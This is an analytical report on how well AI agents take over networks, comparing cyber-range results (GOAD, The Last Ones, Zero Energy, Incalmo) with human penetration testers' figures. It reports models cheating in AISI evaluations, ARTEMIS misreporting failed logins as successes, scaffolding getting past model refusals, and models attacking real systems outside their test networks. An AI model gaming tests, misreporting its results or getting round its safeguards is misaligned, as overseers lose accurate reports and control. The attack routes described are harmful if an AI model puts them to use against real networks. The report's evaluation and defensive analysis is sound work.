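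An attacker succeeds on the imitation network by copying data from a single database, so the Carnegie Mellon results are more comparable to Rapid7's figure for sensitive data (87% of engagements in 2019) than to a domain compromise rate.

In the range "The Last Ones", the attacker starts with access to the network and ends with full control of it. SpecterOps helped design and build the ranges, according to an AISI quote on the firm's sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. Positive Technologies' testers usually needed three to five days on real networks, or 24 to 40 hours at eight working hours a day. By that measure, the range takes somewhat less time to attack than a typical company network, but the two are comparable. Its 32 steps look like far more than the eleven or so in Positive Technologies' 2023 attack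 chains, but nobody has counted both by the same rule.

### What agents did on GOAD

Happe and Cito gave a language model control of a Linux computer on the GOAD network. Their program, cochise, keeps a structured to-do list for the whole test. The model uses the list to choose a task, writes and runs the commands for it, and adds its findings to the list. No human helps during the attack.

In one run, the agent took over a user's account by requesting login data encrypted with the user's password hash and guessing the password from it. Active Directory normally prevents this attack by making users prove who they are before it sends them the data, but administrators can switch this requirement off for individual accounts, and it was off for this one.

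Happe and Cito described their program as the first fully autonomous language-model program to compromise accounts on a realistic test network. It made only initial attempts to move between machines. Their February 2025 result therefore shows that a model could get through the early part of an internal test, but gives little evidence of whether one could gain control of a domain.

Six months later, Horizon3 (2025) announced that NodeZero had become the first AI to solve GOAD completely, in 14 minutes. The software started without a login. Horizon3's *NodeZero Solves GOAD* describes the route:

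| What NodeZero did | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Read information from a domain controller without logging in | Refuse anonymous requests |
| Found login details in scripts | Keep passwords out of scripts |
| Used them as a local administrator on other machines | Remove administrator rights that accounts don't need |
| Copied more credentials from a machine's memory | Use Windows' protections for credentials in memory |
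| Obtained a certificate that let it pose as a domain administrator | Restrict who can request such certificates |
| Moved into the parent domain | Limit what administrators of one domain can do in another |

Horizon3 points out that NodeZero did not exploit unpatched software or spoofable name lookups, two of the most common weaknesses in company tests. NodeZero therefore solved GOAD without some of the easiest methods, although this may also mean that GOAD offers plenty of other easy ones.

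#### Where "50 times faster" comes from

Horizon3 compares the 14 minutes NodeZero took with the 12 to 16 hours it says expert humans typically need. Twelve hours is 51 times as long and sixteen hours is 69 times as long. The company therefore used the more cautious figure, 12 hours.

But it gives no source for the 12 to 16 hours. It doesn't identify the testers or state how many there were, whether they had seen GOAD before, or whether they stopped at the first successful route. These details matter a lot because many people use practice networks to learn and may try every technique they can find. An expert who already had suitable tools and only wanted to finish might need three hours, which would make NodeZero 13 times faster. That is still a large advantage, but the 50-fold speedup is a marketing figure until somebody times human experts under the same conditions.

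The 14-minute result is easier to check because Horizon3 publishes instructions for repeating the run. Horizon3 doesn't say how many attempts NodeZero made or whether its engineers had improved the software by practicing on GOAD, which they were free to do.

Horizon3 also contrasts its result with Carnegie Mellon research in which language models completed less than 30% of the stages of an attack. Those models attacked different networks, so the comparison doesn't show which attacker is better. The announcement omits Incalmo, the system Carnegie Mellon built to help language models complete more of these stages.

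NodeZero's record on live networks is a more useful comparison. It took 14 hours on average to achieve a critical impact there, 60 times as long as it needed for all of GOAD, even though most critical impacts are much smaller than control of a domain. But Horizon3 also reports a domain compromise in 77 seconds among the US defense contractors it tests for the National Security Agency. Some real networks are evidently easier than GOAD, though others take NodeZero much longer.

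### The Carnegie Mellon networks and the value of good tools

Singer and colleagues first tried existing attack systems on 10 of their 40 networks. The systems used leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most had five attempts at each network. Almost all the attempts failed. The best system was simple: the model read instructions written with an expert's help, then typed commands. With Sonnet 4, it copied data from one database on the Equifax network and some of the data on one other network.

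The researchers compared the system's actions with a correct solution for each network. The system had completed only 1% to 30% of the necessary tasks, depending on the model. Models pursued ideas unrelated to the goal, got commands wrong, and used fragile methods that made them lose control of machines they had already taken over. Their context also filled up with old output, which made long attacks harder to manage.

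In Incalmo, the model selects the next step, such as searching a machine or taking over a server, and specialized programs work out the commands and run them. Other programs keep track of the network and the machines and passwords captured so far. With Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, while the best existing system succeeded on 3 using the same model. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

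The same model therefore succeeded on 8% or 93% of the networks, depending on the software around it. Incalmo also worked on most of the networks with Haiku 3.5, a smaller model. When a bare model fails a test, the cause may be its tools more than its ability to plan an attack.

The researchers also tested Caldera, a conventional attack program with over 1,000 built-in actions. It made little progress even with its most exhaustive strategy, so having many techniques was not enough. The same problem may help explain why automated products have low success rates on live networks.

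The result of 37 out of 40 is a poor basis for predicting what would happen in company networks. Singer and colleagues built both the test networks and Incalmo, the system they tested on them. They report that Incalmo can handle layouts it has never seen, but its programs only need to exploit publicly known weaknesses. The networks are also not a random sample, so a 95% range for 37 successes in 40, which would be 80% to 97%, would apply at most to further networks built in the same way.

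### Results on The Last Ones

AISI has published results for "The Last Ones" several times in 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave further results in May. The latest results appear to be in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which covers a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

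| Published | Model | Attempts completed | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| July 2026 | Most capable US models | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

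GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are open-weight models, which means that anyone can download and modify them, so their developers can't later withdraw access.

Ten attempts per model give only a rough measure of reliability. The older version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 attempts and the newer version in 6, but two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 37% of the time. The increase alone is therefore weak evidence of improvement, though the newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The gap between Kimi K3, with 1 success, and the best model, with 7, is less likely to be due to chance, because equally good models would produce a split that wide only about 2% of the time.

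The averages also don't show how far the unsuccessful attempts got. Mythos Preview's 10 attempts in April add up to about 220 steps. The three complete attempts account for 96 of those, or 32 each, so the other seven averaged about 18, which is past the halfway point. The value of a partial attack to an attacker depends on where it stopped, because it can already expose passwords or sensitive data.

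It is often unclear why a model stops. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a model may lack the skill for a particular step or may be unable to sustain a long plan. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the attempt did not test its ability to attack the equipment.

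#### The token limit as a time box

Each attempt ends after 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This limit is much like the fixed time allowed for a human penetration test. AISI found that Mythos Preview's results were still improving at the limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared models at many token limits and concluded that a single low limit increasingly understates what newer models can do.

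The limit is generous compared with most AI tests, but reaching it is a small expense for a company. A full attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. An attacker could afford many attempts at these prices. If a model completes the range 30% of the time, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success.

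McFadyen and colleagues report that the only feedback the models get during an attempt is whether they have finished. The scoring therefore gives them little help in finding the route, because it doesn't show them which steps they have completed or whether they are on the wrong track.

In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that exploits a fault in the test setup may reach the goal without carrying out the intended attack. AISI's results for "The Last Ones" don't include a count of affected attempts, so it is unclear how much cheating inflated them, if at all.

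#### What AISI concludes, and newer models

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it access. It limits the claim to these networks because its ranges have no active defenders, lack much of the security software that companies use, and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. The joint assessment adds that the range contains an intentional attack path. AISI said in April that it couldn't be sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, and the higher scores since then come from the same undefended range.

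Later models may well do better, but they have no published result on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists four cyber capability tests, none of which appears to involve taking over a network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's newest released model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor. These challenges aren't attacks on one complete company network, so the results aren't included in the table above.

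### Ranges and companies, feature by feature

| Feature | Range | Company network | Effect on the range | Has anyone measured the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed solution | Always | Testers succeeded in 67% to 100% of internal tests | Easier | Only indirectly, from human success rates |
| Density of weaknesses | 1.6 steps per machine on The Last Ones | Probably far lower | Easier | No |
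| Irrelevant machines | Few | Often hundreds or thousands | Mostly easier | No |
| Alternative routes | One intended path on The Last Ones, several on GOAD | Often several | Harder on The Last Ones | Only for companies, and incompletely |
| Cost of noise | None | Blocked actions or lost access | Easier | Partly |
| Cost of damage | Engineers can restore the range | Interrupted business | Easier | No |

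#### A guaranteed solution

Designers make sure that a range can be solved, whereas some company networks may have no route to domain administrator that an attacker could find in a reasonable time. Human testers' success rates show that this difference alone can't reduce a good result on ranges to a negligible one in companies. Rapid7's testers found a route in 67% of their internal tests in 2018, so at least that share of the networks had one. If an agent succeeds on 60% of networks that have a route, and routes in companies are as easy to find as those on ranges, it would succeed on at least 40% of networks like those Rapid7 tested (60% of 67%). It would succeed on 60% of networks like those in Positive Technologies' published tests, all of which had a route.

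A guarantee that a solution exists may also change how an attacker behaves, because it gives them a reason to keep looking after days of failure. Researchers could test this by blocking one essential step in a copy of the range without telling the agent, then recording how long it continued and whether it reported a success that hadn't happened.

#### Weak points and irrelevant machines

"The Last Ones" has 32 steps on about 20 machines, so an attacker who examines almost any machine has a fair chance of finding something useful. Rapid7's testers seem to have reported four or five weaknesses per company test in 2019–20, often on networks of several hundred machines or more. But one reported weakness can affect many machines, so nobody can calculate the number of weaknesses per machine from these reports.

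The number of irrelevant machines affects how long the search takes. If an attacker examines N machines in random order and k of them are useful, the average number examined up to and including the first useful one is:

(N + 1)/(k + 1)

An attacker who checked machines in random order would need about 5 checks on average to find one of three useful machines among 20, and about 250 to find one of three among 1,000. The real difference is smaller because scanning software examines hundreds of machines at once, and programs such as BloodHound show which accounts are worth stealing.

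Extra machines can help an attacker. At the energy or utility company that Rapid7 tested, only six machines used the old lookup protocols, and a smaller network might have had none.

Large networks, though, create a problem for language models that conventional software largely avoids. A scan of 1,000 machines can produce 50 times as much text as a scan of 20, and Singer and colleagues found that surplus text hurt models' performance even on networks of no more than 50 machines. Incalmo reduces the problem by storing the information outside the model. To measure the effect of network size, researchers could add several hundred harmless machines to an existing range and run the same agent again.

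#### Alternative routes

AISI arranges its ranges as sequential chains, so an agent that can't complete one step of "The Last Ones" may have no way around it. Many company networks may be easier in this respect because companies often leave attackers another route. Positive Technologies documented about two routes per organization in 2021–22 and may have missed others.

An agent must be very reliable at each step to complete a long chain. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability p, the chance of completing all 32 steps is p³². A 30% success rate then requires p to be about 96.3%, and an agent with that reliability would complete a seven-step chain 77% of the time. The internal part of Positive Technologies' average chain in 2023 was about seven steps long. In 2021–22, an attacker could take over more than half of the organizations in one or two steps.

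The calculation is only a rough guide. If every step were equally difficult, an agent that completes the range 30% of the time would average about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. It must have done better than the calculation assumes on early steps and worse on later ones, so the later steps are probably harder. AISI's steps may also be smaller than Positive Technologies'. Even so, the range's length clearly makes it harder to complete, and an agent that fails there wouldn't necessarily fail against a company with a two-step route.

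GOAD resembles company networks more closely because it contains several routes. MHBench may have several critical assets and an attacker needs to reach only one, so an attack can also succeed despite a failure or two.

#### Noise and damage

These ranges have no security software and no human defenders to investigate when an agent scans every machine or tries the same password on every account. The lack of defenders matters mainly when comparing a range with a real break-in, since testers can usually carry on once noticed. The lack of security software also matters when comparing a range with an ordinary internal test.

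In Picus's 2026 figures, defenses blocked 37% of actions by attackers who had already logged in. At that rate, an attack that needed seven such actions, with only one try at each, would succeed about 4% of the time (0.63⁷). The true success rate could be much higher, because real attackers can try another way and defenses block some actions far more often than others. But an agent that never meets a blocked action on a range hasn't shown that it can recover from one.

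There is a little direct evidence on AI models. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved far more challenges than its predecessor, but its score for evading detection stayed at about 52%, and it had no success against fully hardened targets. This suggests attacking skill can improve without any gain in stealth. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the tests, which used different targets from the three ranges here.

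On a range, an agent can also try an attack that might crash a server, which Rapid7's testers agreed not to do, because engineers can restore the machine afterwards. They need to restore it completely, since traces of earlier attempts will make later agents look better than they are. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the same system.

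RAND recommends testing agents against active defenders, and AISI is planning ranges with monitoring, security software and people or programs that respond to an attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes one possible design, in which an attacking agent faces a defending one. The attacker receives the address of its entry point but no network map or passwords. Running the same attacker with and without the defender would measure the defender's effect. A company that can't switch off its defenses for an experiment can't make this comparison on its own network.

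## What the figures imply for automated attackers on real networks

The newest AI agents could probably take over some company networks without human help once they are inside, but nobody has published a domain compromise rate for them on live networks. Human testers' results suggest that many companies are easier targets than the longest cyber ranges. An agent's success rate is much less certain, because it may miss a route that a person would find. A real intruder also has to get in first, and may lose access if the defenders notice.

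### Why companies may be easier than ranges

Human testers take over about two-thirds or more of the networks they start inside, usually within days. They mostly exploit common weaknesses, such as guessable passwords, and they found a simple route to control at 38% to 61% of Positive Technologies' clients. An automated attacker's low score on the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" may therefore understate the danger it poses to ordinary companies.

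AISI's December 2026 results from a newer range, Zero Energy, strengthen this argument. The range is AISI's hardest so far, and AISI planted no attack path in it. Internal traffic there is signed or encrypted, which should prevent most relaying of captured logins, the technique that topped Rapid7's lists. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started with a network connection but no domain credentials, much like most of Rapid7's testers. They had to recover the password hash of a research domain's built-in administrator, which is roughly equivalent to becoming domain administrator.

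Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra models succeeded without many of the common weaknesses that human testers rely on, so a network with those weaknesses should be easier for them to compromise. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

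However, Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended. A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach protected servers and domain controllers without first taking over the machines at the edge of the network. AISI had also switched off the Windows feature that isolates credentials in memory, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. The network ran security software but had no security team monitoring it.

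By the calculation used earlier for Positive Technologies' perfect record, 12 successes in a row rule out a true success rate below about 78% on Zero Energy. But Zero Energy is a sample of one for estimating the share of networks the model could take over. A model that could take over only a third of similar networks would still have a one in three chance of succeeding on the one AISI happened to build.

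### Finding the route

A human tester who gains full control of a network shows that a route exists, but an AI agent would still have to find it. The most detailed evidence on whether agents can do so comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). In that study, ten professionals and several AI agents attacked a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Everyone received a student's account. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, and the researchers judged their own agent, ARTEMIS, on its first ten hours.

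In ARTEMIS, one language model directs a changing group of others, and a separate component checks their findings before submission. Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity. The better of two ARTEMIS configurations submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid, and outscored nine of the ten professionals. The other configuration outscored five.

The study doesn't measure a domain compromise rate. Most of the machines ran Unix, the network checked logins with a Linux-based system, and participants earned points for individual weaknesses, not for control of the whole network. The scoring also rewarded difficult attacks more, but an attacker who wants a domain has no reason to prefer them over the easy ones that testers normally look for first.

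ARTEMIS missed one of the easiest ways in, which eight of the ten professionals found. They could take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page that required no login. ARTEMIS looked up known flaws in the page's software, reported some minor faults and moved on. The researchers later gave it five more trials with different amounts of help, and it found the opening in two of them. With hints, it also found each of three other weaknesses at least once. Lin and colleagues concluded that ARTEMIS mainly struggled to recognize weaknesses, since it could usually carry out the attack once it was told what to look for.

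*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) recounts an older experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known vulnerabilities when researchers gave it a description of each, but only 7% without the descriptions. GPT-4 is far behind current models, and the Astra models found routes on Zero Energy that AISI hadn't planted, so the gap has probably narrowed a great deal. But a simple route on a human tester's list may still be hard for an agent to find.

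Agents can also find routes that people miss. On the university network, one old server had a management page with encryption so outdated that modern browsers blocked it. The professionals gave up on it, but both ARTEMIS configurations connected without a browser and got in. Human success rates are therefore not an upper limit for agents, which may succeed on some networks where people fail.

#### Following a route to the end

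Lin and colleagues observed that the best professionals often used a new weakness to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and look elsewhere. This tendency does little harm when participants earn points for each finding, but it would matter much more in an attack on a domain, where most findings are useful only for reaching the next machine.

ARTEMIS also reported some failed logins as successful. After these attempts, a website sent it back to the login page with a status code that normally means success, and ARTEMIS treated this as proof that the password was right. A person looking at the screen would have seen at once that the login had failed. An agent that makes this mistake may spend hours on steps that can't succeed without a working login.

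A high score on purpose-built networks can be a poor predictor of performance on a live one. Incalmo succeeded on 37 of Carnegie Mellon's 40 ranges (93%) but found nothing on the university network. It stalled while still exploring the network because its task structure was too rigid. The university network was at least 160 times as large as any of those ranges, and Incalmo used a different model there and received only a list of targets, so this one failure doesn't show that it would fail in every company.

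A more conventional test was no better at predicting performance on the university network. On Cybench, a set of separate hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% when it ran inside ARTEMIS and 45.9% inside a simpler program called CyAgent. On the university network, ARTEMIS with the same model scored nearly three times as many points as CyAgent. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) likewise warns that tests with a single goal can lead organizations to choose agents that later fail unnoticed on realistic targets.

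### What the number of steps does to the odds

Short attack chains are the main reason to expect agents to do better in companies than on long ranges. As in the earlier calculation for "The Last Ones", a chain of n independent steps that each succeed with probability p works with probability pⁿ. If a network has two independent routes of n steps each, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − pⁿ)²

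The table shows the results of these formulas for a two-step route, Positive Technologies' average chains for 2019 (six steps) and 2023 (about eleven steps), and "The Last Ones" (32 steps).

| Success at each step | 2 steps | 6 steps | 11 steps | Two routes of 11 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 26% | 9% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 81% | 53% | 31% | 53% | 3% |
| 95% | 90% | 74% | 57% | 81% | 19% |
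| 99% | 98% | 94% | 90% | 99% | 72% |

An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps would almost never complete the range, but it would take over a company with a two-step route about four times in five. If the only route has 11 steps, adding a second 11-step route would help this agent about as much as shortening the first to six.

These percentages are not forecasts, because firms and range builders count steps differently. The assumption that each step is an independent trial with the same odds is also wrong in several ways.

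#### Retries

An agent can often repeat a step that fails. If each try independently has a 90% chance of working, allowing one retry per step raises the chance of getting past each step to 99%, and the chance of completing 32 steps from 3.4% to 72%. Restarting the whole attack is much less effective. Five complete attempts at 3.4% each give only a 16% chance of at least one success.

Retrying a failed attack is riskier on a company network than on a cyber range. A wrong password may lock an account, a failed attack may crash a server the agent needs, and each attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice. The second try may also fail for the same reason as the first.

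#### Shared causes of failure

A single cause can make many steps succeed or fail together. Suppose 10% of networks run a security product that blocks everything an agent does, and the agent always succeeds on the rest. Its success rate is then 90% for a single step and for a chain of any length, but multiplying the per-step rates would give 31% for a chain of 11 steps.

When two routes share a cause of failure, the formula instead overstates the agent's chance of success. If both 11-step routes can fail only at a server they share, the second route adds nothing and the chance stays at 31%, not 53%. Many company networks probably combine both effects, because their owners use the same security software and settings on most machines. An agent that can defeat one machine's defenses may therefore defeat nearly all of them.

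On Zero Energy, both Astra models succeeded in every attempt they finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Small independent failures would probably have given each model a mixture of successes and failures, so the results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol's failures had a shared cause, the lack of some ability that the attack required. If many companies rely on the same obstacle to stop attackers, a new model that can overcome it could make all of them vulnerable at about the same time.

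#### Unequal steps

An average success rate can conceal one very hard step. Suppose that ten steps each succeed 98% of the time and the eleventh succeeds 10% of the time. The average is still 90%, but the chance of completing the chain is only 8%:

0.98¹⁰ × 0.10 = 0.08

For a given average difficulty, an attacker has the best chance when the steps are independent and equally hard, so the table overstates the attacker's chances wherever difficulty varies. Defenders can protect a network far better by making the hardest step on every route nearly impossible than by making all the easy steps slightly harder, but they first have to know which steps the routes have in common.

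### Getting in and having permission

Internal tests assume the attacker is already inside the network, so estimating the success rate of attacks from the internet also requires the chance of getting in. Rapid7's testers reached the internal network in 21% of external tests in 2019 and took over the domain in 76% of internal ones. If the two stages were independent, about 16% of attacks from the internet would end in control of the domain. The same calculation gives 29% for Solar's tests in 2023 and 96% for Positive Technologies' tests.

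All three estimates are rough. A company with weak outer defenses probably has a weak internal network too, which would make the true figure higher than the product. Many criminals also start with a stolen login that testers don't have. But Rapid7's testers gained full control in only 7% of external tests in 2018, less than half the estimated 16%.

Testers have permission, so nobody will arrest them if they are caught. But they have to leave fragile servers alone and stop when the contract ends, and an intruder can ignore both limits.

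AI agents face an obstacle that human testers don't, since the models that run them may refuse to help. At the university, Claude Code and an agent called MAPTA refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and met no refusals, so the instructions and software around a model can be enough to get past its safeguards. AISI disabled the Astra models' safeguards for its tests, so its results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could make them do. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects models that anyone can download to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027, so refusals may not remain a barrier.

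### Being noticed

A real intruder's chances depend on how soon the defenders notice and whether they act in time. In Rapid7's 2018 data, the testers went unnoticed in 153 of 249 engagements (61%):

| When the defenders noticed | Engagements | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Within an hour | 20 | 8% |
| Later the same day | 20 | 16% |
| Later the same week | 56 | 39% |
| Not at all | 153 | |

The 61% covers external as well as internal tests. It is also probably too high; Rapid7 later conceded this about its figures from before 2019.

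In the 2019 tests where detection was a factor, defenders noticed the testers about 20% of the time before the testers had internal access and 53% of the time afterwards. Rapid7 cautioned that its testers don't usually delete logs or cover their tracks after reaching their goal, so a careful criminal might be harder to notice.

An intruder as skilled as Rapid7's testers would probably gain control of the domain in roughly 36% to 76% of attacks. The testers did so in 76% of internal compromises in 2019. If defenders had stopped every attack they noticed, and had noticed successful and unsuccessful attacks equally often, 47% of those successes would have remained, or 36% of attacks. That lower figure is probably too low, because defenders noticed some testers too late to matter and might have failed to remove others.

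#### Does speed help?

Rapid7 concluded in 2018 that a tester who went unnoticed on the first day would probably never be noticed. Of the 209 testers who went unnoticed that day, 153 (73%) were never noticed, but more than half of all detections came after the first day. An intruder who finishes within a few hours would avoid those later detections. On the 2018 figures, the chance of being noticed in time would be about 8% to 16%, compared with up to 39% for an attack that takes a week.

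However, those times come from attackers working at human speed. An agent may perform a week's worth of suspicious actions in an afternoon, so if defenders react to the number of such actions, the first alarm will come much sooner. Speed may still help the attacker, because defenders need time to investigate an alarm and disconnect a machine. The FBI has warned about ARTEX, an AI attack program that criminals have used since at least August 2026. Its traffic is noisy enough to set off alerts, but the attack may be over before defenders can coordinate a response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

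Defenders get plenty of chances to notice an attack. Positive Technologies reports that 47% of all its testers' actions looked like ordinary work. If that probability applied independently to each of the six steps in the firm's average chain for 2019, about 99% of chains would include at least one step that might give the attack away. Yet the clients' security teams rarely noticed the testers, and in external tests the firm found traces of real attacks that the clients had missed.

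#### Agents and alarms

Agents seem to be improving faster at attacking networks than at hiding. GPT-6 Astra solved all of Irregular's short network-attack tasks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evasion score was nearly the same as Sol's.

One commercial trial gives an idea of how much noise an automated attack can make. Armadin (2026), which sells AI attack software, described a three-day attack on a large institution's live systems, defended by another company, TENEX.ai. Armadin's agents took 17 million actions and found 38 attack paths. The defenders examined 101,169 alerts, about one for every 168 actions. A human team would struggle to read that many alerts in three days, but it might need to understand only one of them to discover the attack. The announcement promotes both companies' products. It gives no domain compromise rate, and a trial at one institution couldn't provide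 a useful one.

### Whose networks the figures describe

Companies that pay for penetration tests may differ from the companies that criminals attack. They usually have a security budget, and returning clients may have fixed what earlier testers found, so companies that never order a test could easily be weaker. But some companies may order a test because they already suspect that their security is poor, which would bias the figures the other way. The testing firms have no comparable results from untested companies, so the size and direction of the bias are unknown.

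Haigh thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. Zero Energy is small and has no real users, forgotten machines or cloud login services. Forgotten machines usually help an attacker, while cloud services could help or hinder one. Most statistics from human testers are too old to show how much cloud services have changed the typical attack route.

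An average success rate across companies also doesn't show how many victims an automated attacker could find, because that depends on how many companies the attacker tries. A company wants to know its own chance of losing its domain, but a criminal with cheap software can try hundreds of companies and pursue the easy ones. At a 5% success rate, attacking 200 companies would produce ten victims on average, so low domain compromise rates for agents would not mean that agents did little harm.

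### Later trials and real attacks

None of the trials of language-model agents on live systems gives a domain compromise rate. The closest figures for any software come from Picus, whose automated tests reached domain administrator at 40% of organizations in 2024 and probably 22% in 2025. Picus's products differ from the agents that AISI tests, so a year-old rate for those products can't be used as an estimate for the Astra models.

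The gap exists partly because a company network is more open-ended than a single machine, which makes control of it hard to turn into a research task. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), more specialized agents exist for gaining higher privileges on a single machine, where researchers can see the whole state of the attack and define success precisely.

British government bodies have tried frontier models on their own systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which models looked for faulty settings in the institute's cloud research platform. Other government teams used models to scan the public code of nine departments and found more than 400 vulnerabilities, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*. Both projects show that models can find real weaknesses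 outside a cyber range, but taking over a Windows domain requires much more than finding a fault in code or cloud settings.

AI models under evaluation also attacked real systems outside their test networks in 2026, as CyberScoop and OpenAI reported, but unplanned incidents like these can't show how often such attacks succeed.

#### What the ARTEX attacks add

The ARTEX attacks are better evidence of what agents can do against organizations that never agreed to a test. ARTEX connects to a language model of the user's choice, divides an attack into tasks and assigns them to several agents. The FBI reported that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in less than three hours. "Privileged access" could mean a domain administrator's account or control of one server or cloud service.

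These attacks support the idea that common weaknesses are often enough. Microsoft found that ARTEX relies on existing tools and introduces no new attack techniques, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. In the installations investigators examined, attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because they are cheap. The attackers evidently didn't need the models that do best on AISI's ranges.

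Press reports on the AI hacking tool ARTEX do not give a reliable success rate. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that, according to the American security firm CrowdStrike, a Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations and compromised at least nine. That would be about 4% or 5%. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* also cites CrowdStrike, but reports that the same group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. If every target were a separate organization among those 200, the rate would be about 70%. "Targets" may instead mean individual systems, or the two articles may cover different periods.

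The figures for the attack on customers of ConnectWise, a cloud backup provider, have a similar problem. iAfrica reports that the attackers tried to enter the Microsoft 365 environments of more than 2,250 customers, and that the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 (about 7%) as compromised. According to press reports, the FBI says the attackers gained access to all of the more than 2,250. The difference may be whether unused access counts as a compromise. The customers were also exposed through the same supplier, so they aren't 2,250 independent tests of an agent's ability.

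The attackers' own records might eventually provide better totals. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, Check Point Research gained access to the databases of ten badly configured ARTEX installations. If such databases record failures as well as successes, investigators could calculate how often the agents got in and how far they went afterwards. To get a domain compromise rate, they would divide the number of networks where an agent went from a foothold to domain administrator by the number where it gained a foothold.
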